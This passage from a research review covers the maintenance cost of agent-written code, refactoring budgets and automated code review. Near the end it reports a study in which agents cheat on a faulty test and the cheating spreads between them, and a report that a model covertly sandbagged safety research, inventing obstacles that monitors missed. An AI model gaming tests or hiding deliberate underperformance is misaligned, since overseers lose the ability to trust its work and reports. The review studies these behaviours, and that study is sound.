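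The study compared the two groups using a hazard ratio, which measures how likely an agent's line is to change at any given moment relative to a person's line. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For changes of all kinds, the ratio was 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.45, so there was no clear difference. For corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes, it was 1.49. After 180 days, these changes had affected 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's, a difference of about 13 lines per thousand.

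The extra repairs also took up people's time. When the agent-written share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a human commit in the following month was corrective were about 8.6% higher. If 20% of human commits had been corrective before, that share would rise to about 21.4%. Agents may not have caused all of this modest increase, because a project that is growing quickly might both use more agents and need more repairs. Results also varied widely between projects, and agents' code tended to need more maintenance in those that merged more pull requests without review.

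Different agents had quite different records. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 37,623 pull requests from five agents and from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. One measure was whether a merged change was followed within 90 days by a revert, a commit that undoes earlier work:

| Author | Followed by a revert |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
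| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people, and they did so in opposite directions, which an average over all agents would hide. The figures can't be used to rank the agents by skill, because people chose which agent to use for which job. Kraishan also identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, so some of these reverts may have undone a different change to the same file.

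Kraishan also counted the later commits to that file and divided by the size of the pull request:

churn = 100 × follow-up commits / lines changed.

Kraishan measured churn as follow-up commits per 100 lines changed, and found that no agent had significantly higher churn than people. Claude Code had the lowest, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, against 52 for people. Three follow-up commits to pull requests of those sizes would give a churn of 0.6 for Claude Code and 5.8 for people, very close to the reported medians of 0.5 and 5.3. Without dividing by size, the difference between Claude Code and people was negligible.

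Liu and colleagues ran analysis tools before and after each of some 302,600 AI-authored commits in 6,299 repositories and found 484,366 new issues, 89.3% of which were code smells. Of the issues they could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. The rest were gone, but an issue can disappear because its file was deleted, not only because someone fixed it. They analysed only commits by AI tools, so their figures don't show whether people would have left fewer issues. The figures also don't measure how much trouble the remaining issues caused.

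*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) proposes a study comparing agents with human developers, but has no results yet. The researchers plan to return mature open-source projects to their state before a developer resolved an issue, have agents resolve the same issue, and compare the two solutions with tools such as SonarQube and CodeScene. They will use only changes from before 2021, when AI tools had written little of the code. To estimate long-term effects, they will add the differences for individual issues to the project's real history. The study could show whether agents' solutions look worse, but because each agent will start from the developers' code, it won't show how agents or people cope with building on those solutions.

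### How measurement decides the verdict

Field studies of the same question often disagree, partly because they measure it differently. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined 854,139 lines that 2,802 pull requests had added to 215 projects, and varied nine choices that such studies have to make. These include how to follow a line when it moves, whether to count third-party code copied into a project, whether to weight lines or pull requests equally, and how to decide why someone changed a line. Combining the choices that affect how long code appears to last gave 88 analyses of the same data.

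Whether Devin's code appeared to change sooner than people's depended on the method of analysis. When Rahman and colleagues compared code across projects and treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner. When they allowed for the fact that lines in one project often change together, only 3 of 22 did, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. In one project, a single commit that tidied the code's style changed 128 of Devin's lines, which an analysis that treats lines as independent would count as 128 pieces of evidence against Devin. When the researchers compared Devin's code only with people's code in the same project, no analysis found a difference.

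The results were more consistent for agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly Copilot. The choices changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction, and about half of the analyses found that these agents' code lasted longer than people's. The pull requests all date from before August 2025, so we can't infer much about more recent agents from either result.

The tidying commit also shows why bug fixes are hard to count. Its message began with "fix:", so a keyword classifier labelled it a bug fix. Rahman and colleagues labelled 618 commits by hand and measured how well different classifiers agreed with those labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Keyword rules scored 0.38 and language models about 0.7, close to the 0.68 agreement between two people. After the researchers corrected for the language models' errors, bug fixes made up about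 24% of the changes to Devin's code, other agents' code and people's code alike.

This weakens Xia and Miller's finding that agents' code needs more repairs but doesn't overturn it. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, they also found no overall difference in how soon code changed, but the result for bug fixes depended on the classifier. Xia and Miller used a more elaborate classifier, with a language model for unclear cases. It scored 0.94 on 100 commits that one of them labelled by hand. Their data also ran until May 2026, so they may have captured a real difference that didn't exist in 2025.

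### Costs to agents and costs to people

The field studies also disagree about who repairs agents' code. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the later changes to it, counting by commit, and agents were not the main maintainers under any of the other units or time windows they tried. They also describe a study by Takerngsaksiri and others in which the same agent made 69.6% of the follow-up fixes to its pull requests. Xia and Miller's result falls in between, with agents' commits accounting for close to half of the bug fixes to agents' lines. Some of the gap may come from the later period Xia and Miller studied, and some from their counting a commit as an agent's if its message named an agent as co-author, even when a person had done part of the work.

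If people do many of the repairs, SWE-Maintain's reassuring result covers only part of the maintenance, because its tests measured whether another session of the same agent could continue the work. Patel and colleagues considered testing how well people build on agents' code, but decided against it because they would have had to recruit many developers. The field studies include people but count lines and commits rather than hours, so a bug fix that took five minutes can look the same as one that took two days. An unchanged line is also hard to interpret, because it may be well written or so confusing that nobody wants to touch it.

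Poor structure may hinder people more than agents. Developers work more slowly in files with low Code Health scores. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds for a few cents, while an engineer investigating an outage may need an hour to work out which of its branches matters. Poor structure could therefore slow a team that still relies on people to review and repair agents' work, and none of the agent benchmarks would detect the delay.

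## Do refactoring budgets work for agents?

An organisation that reserves 20% of its engineers' week for refactoring protects that time from new features, which almost always seem more urgent. Agents weaken this reason for a budget because a manager who wants both a feature and a cleanup can run two sessions at the same time. A team that relied on agents would hardly need a refactoring budget if working hours were all it protected.

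But even with cheap labour, somebody has to notice that the code needs cleaning up, pay for the tokens, and make sure that the program still behaves as before. An agent whose task ends when a feature works has no instruction to do any of this. If people review the changes, they also have to divide their attention between cleanup and features, much as programmers used to divide their hours.

### OpenAI's Fridays

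A team at OpenAI started with a refactoring budget like those human teams use, but later dropped it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the team's internal product, for which Codex wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. Five months after work began in late August 2025, the repository held about a million lines. The team had grown from three engineers to seven and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

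Codex copies the patterns it finds in a repository, including poor ones, so the code gradually became less consistent. At first the engineers spent every Friday, 20% of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Lopopolo says only that this didn't scale, but his other figures suggest why. Each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day, or 14 in four days, which left about 34 minutes of an eight-hour Friday to clean up each one. If the agents' output doubled, the engineer would have 17 minutes for each. On a human team, the same people write the code and clean it up, so a fixed share of their time keeps roughly in step with the amount of code. Agents can produce more code without giving the engineers any more time to clean it up.

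The team replaced its Friday cleanup with written rules and regular cleanup by agents. It keeps the rules, which it calls "golden principles", in the repository. One is to use a shared helper function instead of writing a new one. Another is to check the structure of data where it enters the program, so that agents don't write code based on a guess about it. Background Codex tasks regularly look for code that breaks the rules, update a quality grade for each part of the product, and open small refactoring pull requests. Engineers can review most of these pull requests in under a minute, and the changes then merge automatically.

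Other checks prevent some of the debt. The team uses linters, programs that test code against fixed rules, to limit file size and control which parts of the program may depend on which. Codex wrote the linters too, and their error messages give the agent instructions for fixing the problem. When a reviewer's comment or a user's bug report reveals a new kind of mistake, the team adds a rule against it to the documentation. If agents keep making the mistake, the team turns the rule into a check.

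Lopopolo compares the cleanup to garbage collection, in which a running program regularly frees memory that it no longer needs. He prefers many small repayments to occasional large ones, partly because daily cleanup catches a bad pattern before agents have copied it for weeks. Fowler's arithmetic treats the cost of refactoring (R) as fixed, but copying makes it grow. Suppose the number of copies rises by 5% each working day and every copy takes the same effort to fix. After t days, the cost is

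R × 1.05^t.

If the cost of a cleanup grows by 5% each working day, a delay of five days raises it by 28%, and a delay of 60 days, about a quarter of a year, makes it nearly 19 times as high. The 5% is made up, and nobody seems to have measured the real rate. At 5%, though, cleaning up weekly is nearly as good as cleaning up daily. Friday cleanups probably went badly because people did the work, not because they did it only once a week.

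Lopopolo writes that OpenAI's team doesn't yet know how well the architecture of a fully agent-written system will hold together over years, where human judgement helps most, or how the approach will change as models improve. He gives no measure of debt before and after the switch. The rules, linters and cleanup tasks developed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Engineers now spend some of the old 20% deciding what the rules should be, and Lopopolo doesn't estimate how much.

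### When reviewers become the bottleneck

Meta has tried automatic cleanup on a much larger scale. *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* (Mockus, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RACER, a system that searches the company's code for problems such as unused functions, outdated calls and overly complex functions. RACER ranks the problems, has an agent write a fix, tests the result and sends it to an engineer. The paper cites earlier reports that this kind of improvement work takes up 4% to 14% of all development effort.

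The researchers found that RACER's improvements to files reduced later maintenance effort at least as much as people's did. RACER also saved engineers time overall, even counting the work of building it. The researchers work for Meta, and RACER takes on only a limited set of tasks, but this is good evidence that cleanup by agents can serve the purpose of a human refactoring budget.

An engineer still has to approve each of RACER's changes, and Mockus and colleagues found that this limits how much the system can do. More output can leave reviewers facing a "wall of diffs" (a diff is Meta's term for a proposed change), so RACER takes account of how many changes each reviewer already has waiting. Meta has also set up groups of reviewers for RACER's work and created metrics that give people credit for it. Meta had to motivate people to review cleanup, which is close to the problem that refactoring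 budgets were meant to solve.

### Two purchases of cleanup

Adam Tornhill, the founder of CodeScene, had agents refactor a large old program, which CodeScene identifies as the C code of the video game Street Fighter III. *Software Engineering LLMs* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents raised 300,000 lines from a Code Health score of 5.6 to 10 in three weeks and 2,903 commits, and that running the model cost about $4,000. CodeScene's *Case Study* says a project like this would traditionally have taken 12 to 18 months. CodeScene sells the tool that guided the agents and calculated the score, and a vendor is more likely to publish a success than a failure.

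The $4,000 also leaves out a lot of work. Tornhill had a playbook of refactoring instructions for this program, revised during the project, and special checks that the program's behaviour hadn't changed. Ebrahimi and colleagues maintain a coding model that serves more than 100,000 developers at a large technology company, and they couldn't prepare a playbook and checks like these for every repository. They wanted to know how much an agent could improve code with one common procedure and a fixed budget.

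They chose five open-source projects and gave Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, a total of $1,500. The agent used CodeScene's reports to find something to refactor and, where necessary, first wrote tests that recorded what the code currently did. It kept a change only if the tests passed and Code Health rose. It continued until it found no more acceptable changes or ran out of money. The five runs took almost 99 hours and used 2.18 billion tokens. The last column divides each project's cost by its gain in Code Health:

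| Project | Lines of code | Code Health before | Code Health after | Cost | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arktype | 32,617 | 8.89 | 8.99 | $268 | $2,684 |
| Participle | 7,859 | 8.04 | 8.46 | $454 | $1,082 |
| ABS | 6,596 | 6.93 | 7.43 | $426 | $852 |
| Aiomonitor | 2,653 | 8.19 | 8.67 | $186 | $388 |
| Dateutil | 5,725 | 3.88 | 5.64 | $165 | $94 |

The agent ran out of budget on Arktype, Participle and ABS before it had finished. Dateutil improved the most and cost the least, probably because it began with by far the lowest score and had the most obvious problems. But its run ended because the agent found no further acceptable change, and its final code health score of 5.64 was still below every other project's starting score. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that the gains were modest and uneven, and turned to training a model to refactor better.

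Each point of Code Health cost Tornhill about $3 per thousand lines, compared with $16 for Dateutil and between $82 and $146 for the other four. The playbook may explain much of this difference, because with it the agent doesn't have to work out a new fix each time a problem recurs. But the projects also differed in language, size and starting score, and Tornhill had only one program, so we can't separate the playbook's effect from those of other factors.

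Neither price includes the time people would need to check the work. In the five-project study, the agent kept 93 changes. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spent ten minutes reading each one, the review would take 15.5 hours and cost $1,550, slightly more than the tokens cost. At the same pace, reviewing Tornhill's 2,903 commits would take 484 hours, or about 12 working weeks, four times as long as the whole project took. Cleanup on that scale is cheap only if automatic checks replace most of the human review.

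### A break-even at agent prices

Agents' cleanup has a price in dollars, so we can compare it with a saving in dollars. Let C be the cost of the cleanup, Δ the gain in Code Health, s the share of review spending that each point saves, and V the amount the team will later spend on having agents review changes to that code. The cleanup pays for itself when

V × s × Δ > C, or equivalently V > C / (s × Δ).

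The review study by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues puts s between 3.5% and 6.1%, depending on the model. For Dateutil, where 1.76 points cost $165, the later review spending would have to reach between

165 / (0.061 × 1.76) ≈ $1,500 and 165 / (0.035 × 1.76) ≈ $2,700.

For Arktype, where a tenth of a point cost $268, it would have to reach between

268 / (0.061 × 0.10) ≈ $44,000 and 268 / (0.035 × 0.10) ≈ $77,000.

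Suppose an agent's review of one pull request costs $1, a generous estimate for most models. At the OpenAI project's rate of about 300 pull requests a month, Dateutil's cleanup would pay for itself in five to nine months, and Arktype's in 12 to 21 years.

This is only an illustration. It assumes that better structure causes the savings, although the link between Code Health and tokens disappeared once the researchers controlled for file length. It also assumes that later changes fall on files that improved as much as the project's average. It leaves out defects and all human time, either of which could easily reverse the result. At $100 an hour, cleaner code would cover Dateutil's bill if it saved an engineer two hours, and Arktype's if it saved three. So an organisation whose engineers still read and repair the code could justify far more cleanup than one that counts only tokens.

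*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates software teams over two years and includes defects. The model team can pay for agents to do work such as writing features, fixing bugs, refactoring and reviewing code. A search looks for the cheapest combination that keeps up with demand in each of 432 scenarios. In the simulation, debt makes new bugs more likely and harder for reviewers to find. The cheapest teams often buy little or no refactoring when the bugs that reach users are cheap, but refactoring becomes worthwhile when those bugs are expensive. Herbold's cost for a serious bug ranges from $25,000 in a simple web application to $7 million in a safety-critical system such as a medical device, while a refactoring job costs about $2 to $8 at normal prices.

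These results depend on the assumption that debt causes bugs. Neither SWE-Maintain nor Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment found that poorly structured code made recent agents fail more often, so Herbold may overstate the value of refactoring in a team that relies entirely on agents. But he also assumes that debt never slows people down, which would understate the value of refactoring in a team of people and agents. His simulation is most useful as a warning against setting a standard percentage for refactoring. An organisation that runs a hospital's software has reason to pay for cleanup that would be a waste of money for a company with a small website, even if the code is identical.

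### What a vague request buys

How much useful refactoring an agent does also depends on what it has to aim for. Hagatulah and colleagues ran an agent on each file twice, once using its own judgement and once with CodeScene's report of the file's code smells. In the run with the report, the agent could request a new one after each edit and was told to continue until no smells remained. They counted a refactoring as effective if the program still passed its hidden tests and its Code Health had gone up.

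| | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective, own judgement | 17.6% | 33.6% | 34.4% |
| Effective, with reports | 42.8% | 54.8% | 60.3% |
| Passed the tests, own judgement | 62.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Passed the tests, with reports | 59.8% | 68.6% | 78.7% |
| Average tokens, own judgement | 40,402 | 36,808 | 54,493 |
| Average tokens, with reports | 213,673 | 197,518 | 161,660 |

An agent that relied on its own judgement mostly renamed things. Renamed variables made up 41% of its changes in Java and 57% in Python. With the reports, it did much more of what people usually mean by refactoring. The share of Java changes that moved part of a long function into a new one rose from 6% to 45%. A team that sets aside money for "cleanup" without further instructions may therefore get many tidy-looking pull requests while most of its debt remains.

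However, reports increased the number of tokens used per effective refactoring, calculated by dividing the average tokens by the share of refactorings that were effective. With reports, this figure was about 1.7 times as high in Python, 2.2 times in C++ and 3.3 times in Java. The successes were also larger, with files ending at higher scores, so the extra tokens were not simply wasted.

Some of the improvement also reflects how the researchers measured it, because the agent was working towards the same score they used to judge it. When it split up long Java functions, it often passed many separate values between the pieces, and the number of functions with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825. The agent had replaced one kind of smell with another, and a reviewer would have to notice the new one.

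The reports helped most in code that was already fairly healthy. In the study's statistical model, they helped only when a file started with a score above 4.9 in C++, 5.9 in Java or 7.1 in Python. Below those scores, the agent was more likely to break the program while restructuring it. These thresholds are rough, because few files had very low scores, and only ten Python files started below 6.

This seems to conflict with the result for Dateutil, where the worst code produced the cheapest gains. The difference probably comes from testing. Hagatulah and colleagues used a small open model that had no access to the tests, and in the few session logs they read, the agent seldom ran the program before finishing. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a much stronger model that could run tests, write missing ones and discard any change that failed. An organisation that wants to clean up its worst code should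 therefore pay for tests first. Without them, an agent is most likely to do unnoticed damage in the files that would benefit most from refactoring.

### Agents that keep refactoring

An engineer with nothing left to clean up on a Friday usually goes back to other work. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri et al., 2026) tested whether agents also stop when there is little left to improve. It used 60 Java programs in that state, of which 50 were short solutions to standard problems such as sorting and ten were highly graded student projects. For each program, a simulated developer asked Codex or Claude Code ten times in a row to refactor the code, without naming a problem or a goal. Across five models, this came to 3,000 turns.

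Complexity, code smells and SonarQube's measure of technical debt fell sharply in the first turn and then levelled off. Yet the agents changed the code in 2,546 of the 3,000 turns (85%). Later turns added code and made classes more dependent on one another. Agents created new functions and classes far more often than they merged existing ones, and sometimes deleted code they had added a few turns earlier.

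On the short programs, agents changed a total of 8 to 31 times the original number of lines before they first left the code alone, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 left the code alone soonest, in the third turn on average, but it started editing again when the requests continued and went on to change almost seven times the original number of lines. On the student projects, it edited the code in 72% of the turns where its reply indicated that no more changes were needed. Jiang and colleagues identified those replies by keywords, so some may have meant something else.

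The simulated developer was deliberately unreasonable, and few people would ask an agent to refactor a sorting program ten times. Jiang and colleagues also didn't check whether the programs still worked afterwards. In smaller tests, however, agents kept editing even when a simulated expert gave more specific directions, and when they worked on large real programs such as Elasticsearch. When the researchers had GPT-5.5 reason more, it undid and redid more of its own work.

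A scheduled cleanup task could behave much like that developer. An agent instructed every night to improve the code will probably find something to change each time, whether or not the code needs it. OpenAI's tasks are less prone to this because they look for violations of specific rules, so an agent can report that it found none. A score alone offers less protection. In one session that Hagatulah and colleagues examined, the agent rewrote a file several times without improving its score of 9.68, then stopped.

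### Setting the budget

A refactoring budget should be measured in whatever the team is shortest of. For people, that was working hours. With agents, a shortage of tokens is often not what holds a project back, though tokens look like the natural replacement for hours. LaunchDarkly, a software company, used agents to rewrite an old part of its product, with limits of six weeks and $10,000 in inference. In a talk published by IT Revolution, one of the people responsible says the $10,000 limit was a colleague's idea and that they would have paid $100,000 or $200,000 for meaningful progress. LaunchDarkly reports that the team missed the six-week deadline, even with agents writing the code. The project was saved by the old code, which showed exactly how the new version should behave.

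A better unit is the time people have to review cleanup, with a token limit only to prevent accidents. Five hours of review a week is enough for 30 changes that take ten minutes each, or 300 that take one minute because they are small and well tested. This gives a team a reason to improve its checks before it does more refactoring. Unlike a share of the agents' working time, this budget doesn't grow just because the agents get faster.

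The team also needs a rule for when to spend the budget. As with reviews of a debt register, it makes more sense to base this on the number of changes to the code than on the calendar. The team can clean up a piece of code when agents and people change it often and someone has found a specific problem. A low score isn't enough by itself. *Continuous Autonomous Refactoring* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that teams often know that many of the thousands of smells an analysis tool reports are intentional. A deeply nested function might keep a system fast, or two services might each have their own copy of a check because sharing one caused failures in the past. Unless the team records these exceptions, an agent will keep trying to remove them.

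Counting changes also misses code that people avoid because they are afraid of it. AI Engineer (2026) describes this at Wisedocs, a company that processes medical claims, where developers avoided old code spread over more than ten repositories until improving it became a business requirement. Such code would have a low change count because it was so hard to work with. To find it, a team could also ask, whenever it plans a feature, which code people would rather work around than change.

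The stopping rule matters more for agents than it did for people. Ebrahimi and colleagues let their agent keep any change that passed the tests and raised the score. That is a sensible minimum, but it allows the agent to keep spending money on tiny gains. The agent made 19 accepted changes to Arktype, at about $14 each, for a total gain of a tenth of a point. A team can avoid this by deciding in advance what a point is worth. If it expects to spend $10,000 on reviewing changes to a project and each point saves 5% of that, a point is worth $500 in saved tokens, plus whatever the team thinks it saves in human time and failures. Counting tokens alone, the cleanups of Dateutil and Aiomonitor would have been worthwhile, and the agent should have stopped much earlier on the other three projects. The team should also watch a measure that the agent isn't trying to improve, such as the total amount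 of code, in case the agent is only replacing one code smell with another.

Tornhill argues that a single large cleanup isn't enough, and that agents need the same feedback in everyday development to keep the code healthy. But between triggers, the team should leave the rest of the refactoring budget unspent. Managers of human teams have good reason to insist that engineers use all of their refactoring time, because any leftover hours will go to features. An agent will use its whole budget, and when there is nothing left to fix, it will spend the remainder on changes that somebody has to review.

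## Can auditing every change replace care in writing it?

Reviewers have limited time, so they skip some pull requests and skim others, and authors wait for replies. Asking a colleague to redo working code may also cause an argument. Teams could tolerate these limits because most programmers took some care before anyone checked their work. An agent lacks a programmer's reasons for taking care, but software can check everything it writes. If those checks are good enough, it may not matter how careful the agent was.

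Some companies are already moving this way. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a company where AI tools roughly doubled the number of pull requests per engineer. Automated review overtook human review, but the load on each remaining human reviewer roughly doubled.

A team can run the cheapest checks first and save people's time for last:

| Check | Debt it can detect | Debt it tends to miss |
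|---|---|---|
| Tests carried forward from earlier tasks | Inherited test failures | Poor structure, and behaviour nobody tested |
| Static rules | Code debt with a recognisable form, such as very long functions | The same logic written in different words |
| Review by a model | Bugs, and some poor structure | Problems that depend on knowledge from outside the change |
| Review by a person | Poor design, and conflicts with unwritten requirements | Anything the reviewer has no time to read closely |

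### Tests and static rules

Carrying tests forward means keeping every test from earlier tasks and running them all on each new change. In SWE-Maintain, inherited test failures accounted for the whole disadvantage of building on agents' code, so this check addresses the most damaging debt the experiments found. It also catches a mistake while the session that caused it is still running.

Static rules can catch debt in code that works. A complexity limit, for example, would have flagged the main function that grew to 240 lines in SlopCodeBench. But rules work by matching patterns, and agents' duplication often has no obvious pattern. A programmer in a hurry tends to copy and paste, which leaves matching text, while an agent that doesn't find an existing function writes a new one that does the same job with different names and layout.

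Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for this second kind of duplication. They first compared ordinary measures across 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects and found little difference between agents and people. Agents added about 24 lines per changed file and people 23, and highly complex additions were rare in both groups. The researchers then examined 617 pull requests from one project, crewAI. They used a model to turn each function into a list of numbers, v, such that functions that do similar things get similar lists. A pull request's redundancy score is the closest match between any new function f and any existing function g:

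redundancy = max cos(v(f), v(g)),

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. The average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, or 1.87 times as high for agents.

These scores measure resemblance, so they don't show how many functions were real duplicates, and crewAI may not be typical. But the study shows that a codebase can pass its size and complexity rules while agents keep reimplementing code it already contains. A team could make the comparison a rule too, flagging any new function that closely resembles an old one. Somebody would still have to decide which matches matter, and the comparison took so much computing that Huang and colleagues limited their analysis to one project.

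### How many bugs model reviewers find

A model can look for problems that nobody has written a rule for. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how well this works. The researchers collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught about half before merging. Developers had found and fixed the rest later, and the researchers traced each of these back to the pull request that introduced it. For each bug, review agents received the pull request and a copy of the project as it stood at the time. They could run the code, weren't told that it contained a bug, and had to rank their findings by severity.

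Claude Opus 5 did best, with 71.9% of the bugs among its top five findings. Five months earlier, the best result was 47.7%, from Opus 4.6. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Human reviewers and Opus 5 together would have found 82.1%. Newer models probably do better, but the benchmark can include only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, so the share of all bugs that go undetected is unknown.

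Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large private codebases. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Agents were also less likely to find bugs in large changes, which are common when agents write the code. Across six large models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in about 8% of their turns.

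Sometimes the text around the code misled the models reviewing it. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. The code didn't do it, but every model approved the faulty line. An agent that writes a confident description of its own work could mislead an automated reviewer in the same way.

Other benchmarks give lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on 174 known defects, and the best found about a third. It also tested a commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist. Its comments were useful 78% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judges a reviewer by whether its comments seem sensible could badly overestimate how many defects it catches.

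All of these figures are about bugs. Yang and colleagues removed comments about style, naming and refactoring when they built their benchmark, so the 71.9% is weak evidence about code debt. The evidence on code debt is limited and less encouraging. In their benchmark, people did better than agents on bugs that affected maintainability (odds ratio 2.7), although agents did better on severe bugs. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that automated reviewers identified only about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. When Gullstrand Heander and colleagues had one agent fix everything that four review agents had reported, the median Code Health score didn't change.

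### When writer and reviewer share a blind spot

Reviewing code with the same model that wrote it can still help, because the model may be able to detect flaws that it failed to avoid while writing. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 of their own programs, each with a security flaw confirmed by a theorem prover, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. They identified 70 of the flaws (78.7%). This supports the idea that review can make up for carelessness, at least when the reviewer is told what kind of problem to look for.

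The remaining flaws are harder to remove by adding more reviews. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family are likely to make correlated errors, because they share training data and methods. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of bugs. If a second reviewer's mistakes were independent, the two together would miss only

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

Now suppose that 20% of bugs fall in a blind spot that every session of the model shares, and that each session misses one in eight of the others. A single reviewer still misses 30%, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But k reviewers together miss

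0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125^k,

which is about 21% for two reviewers and never falls below 20%, however many the team adds. The problem could be worse when the same model wrote the code, because a blind spot that hides a mistake from the reviewer may also have caused the writer to make it.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers' errors are far from independent. The top five findings from one review by GPT-5.6 Sol included 57.3% of the bugs. Having a coordinating agent combine three such reviews raised this only to 60.8%, at about three and a half times the cost. If the reviews' errors were independent, all three would have missed about 8% of the bugs (0.427³), but the combined review missed 39.2%. The coordinating agent may have dropped some correct findings, so the reviews missing the same bugs may not explain the whole gap. Combining reviews from three different models did no better,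 finding 59.8%.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured the overlap directly. One model wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors, and several models reviewed them. Of the errors that at least one of two reviews found, both found 52.2% when the same model did both reviews, and 37% to 46% when the models differed. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, that pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer. Because the errors were planted, the experiment also can't show whether a model overlooks the mistakes it makes itself.

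Different models can make the same mistakes too. Song cites a study of more than 350 models in which, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, chance alone would give 33%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so this problem may persist as models improve.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested a model's review of its own real mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution, without running it, and either kept it or replaced it with a corrected version. The table shows how many final programs passed the hidden tests:

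| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own programs, it fixed three and broke three others. That fits a shared blind spot, but GPT-5.5 improved a lot by reviewing its own work. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13. The reviewer's ability therefore seems to matter at least as much as its independence. A weaker reviewer could make a stronger writer's code worse by rewriting it, so teams should rerun the tests after every correction.

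*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents will replace human inspection, but accepts that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family may have related blind spots. To reduce missed defects, it proposes approving a change only when several independent agents, potentially based on different models, agree. This could catch more bugs than the combined reviews did, because a single objection would block the change, but any reviewer's false alarm would also block good code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models tend to criticise correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

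### Bad examples that spread after rejection

Rejecting a bad change keeps it out of the program, but other agents may still learn from it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

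Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the team's shared record, about a third, went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The timing of a correction made a large difference. After an honest teammate warned that the test was faulty, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had marked it as accepted. A later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. A team could also keep rejected code where other agents can't read it, although nobody has tested whether that stops cheating from spreading.

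Agents' lack of memory limited how much cheating carried over. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Shortcuts in a repository would probably have a longer-lasting effect, because every new session can read them.

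Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test, though faulty tests should be less common in real work. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Choosing a model that behaves like this may help more than adding another reviewer.

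Monitoring can also miss poor work that an agent doesn't disclose. According to extracts in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles on safety research tasks, and that the company's monitors didn't flag most of these sessions.

### What human review adds

Field evidence that human review reduces maintenance burden is suggestive but weak. Xia and Miller measured this burden in each of 177 projects by estimating how quickly agents' lines changed compared with people's. The burden was about 6% higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests merged without review. The confidence interval runs from almost nothing to about 12%, and the six project characteristics in their model together explained only 6% of the variation in burden. Projects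 that skip review may also be careless in other ways, so the study doesn't show that more review would have reduced the burden.

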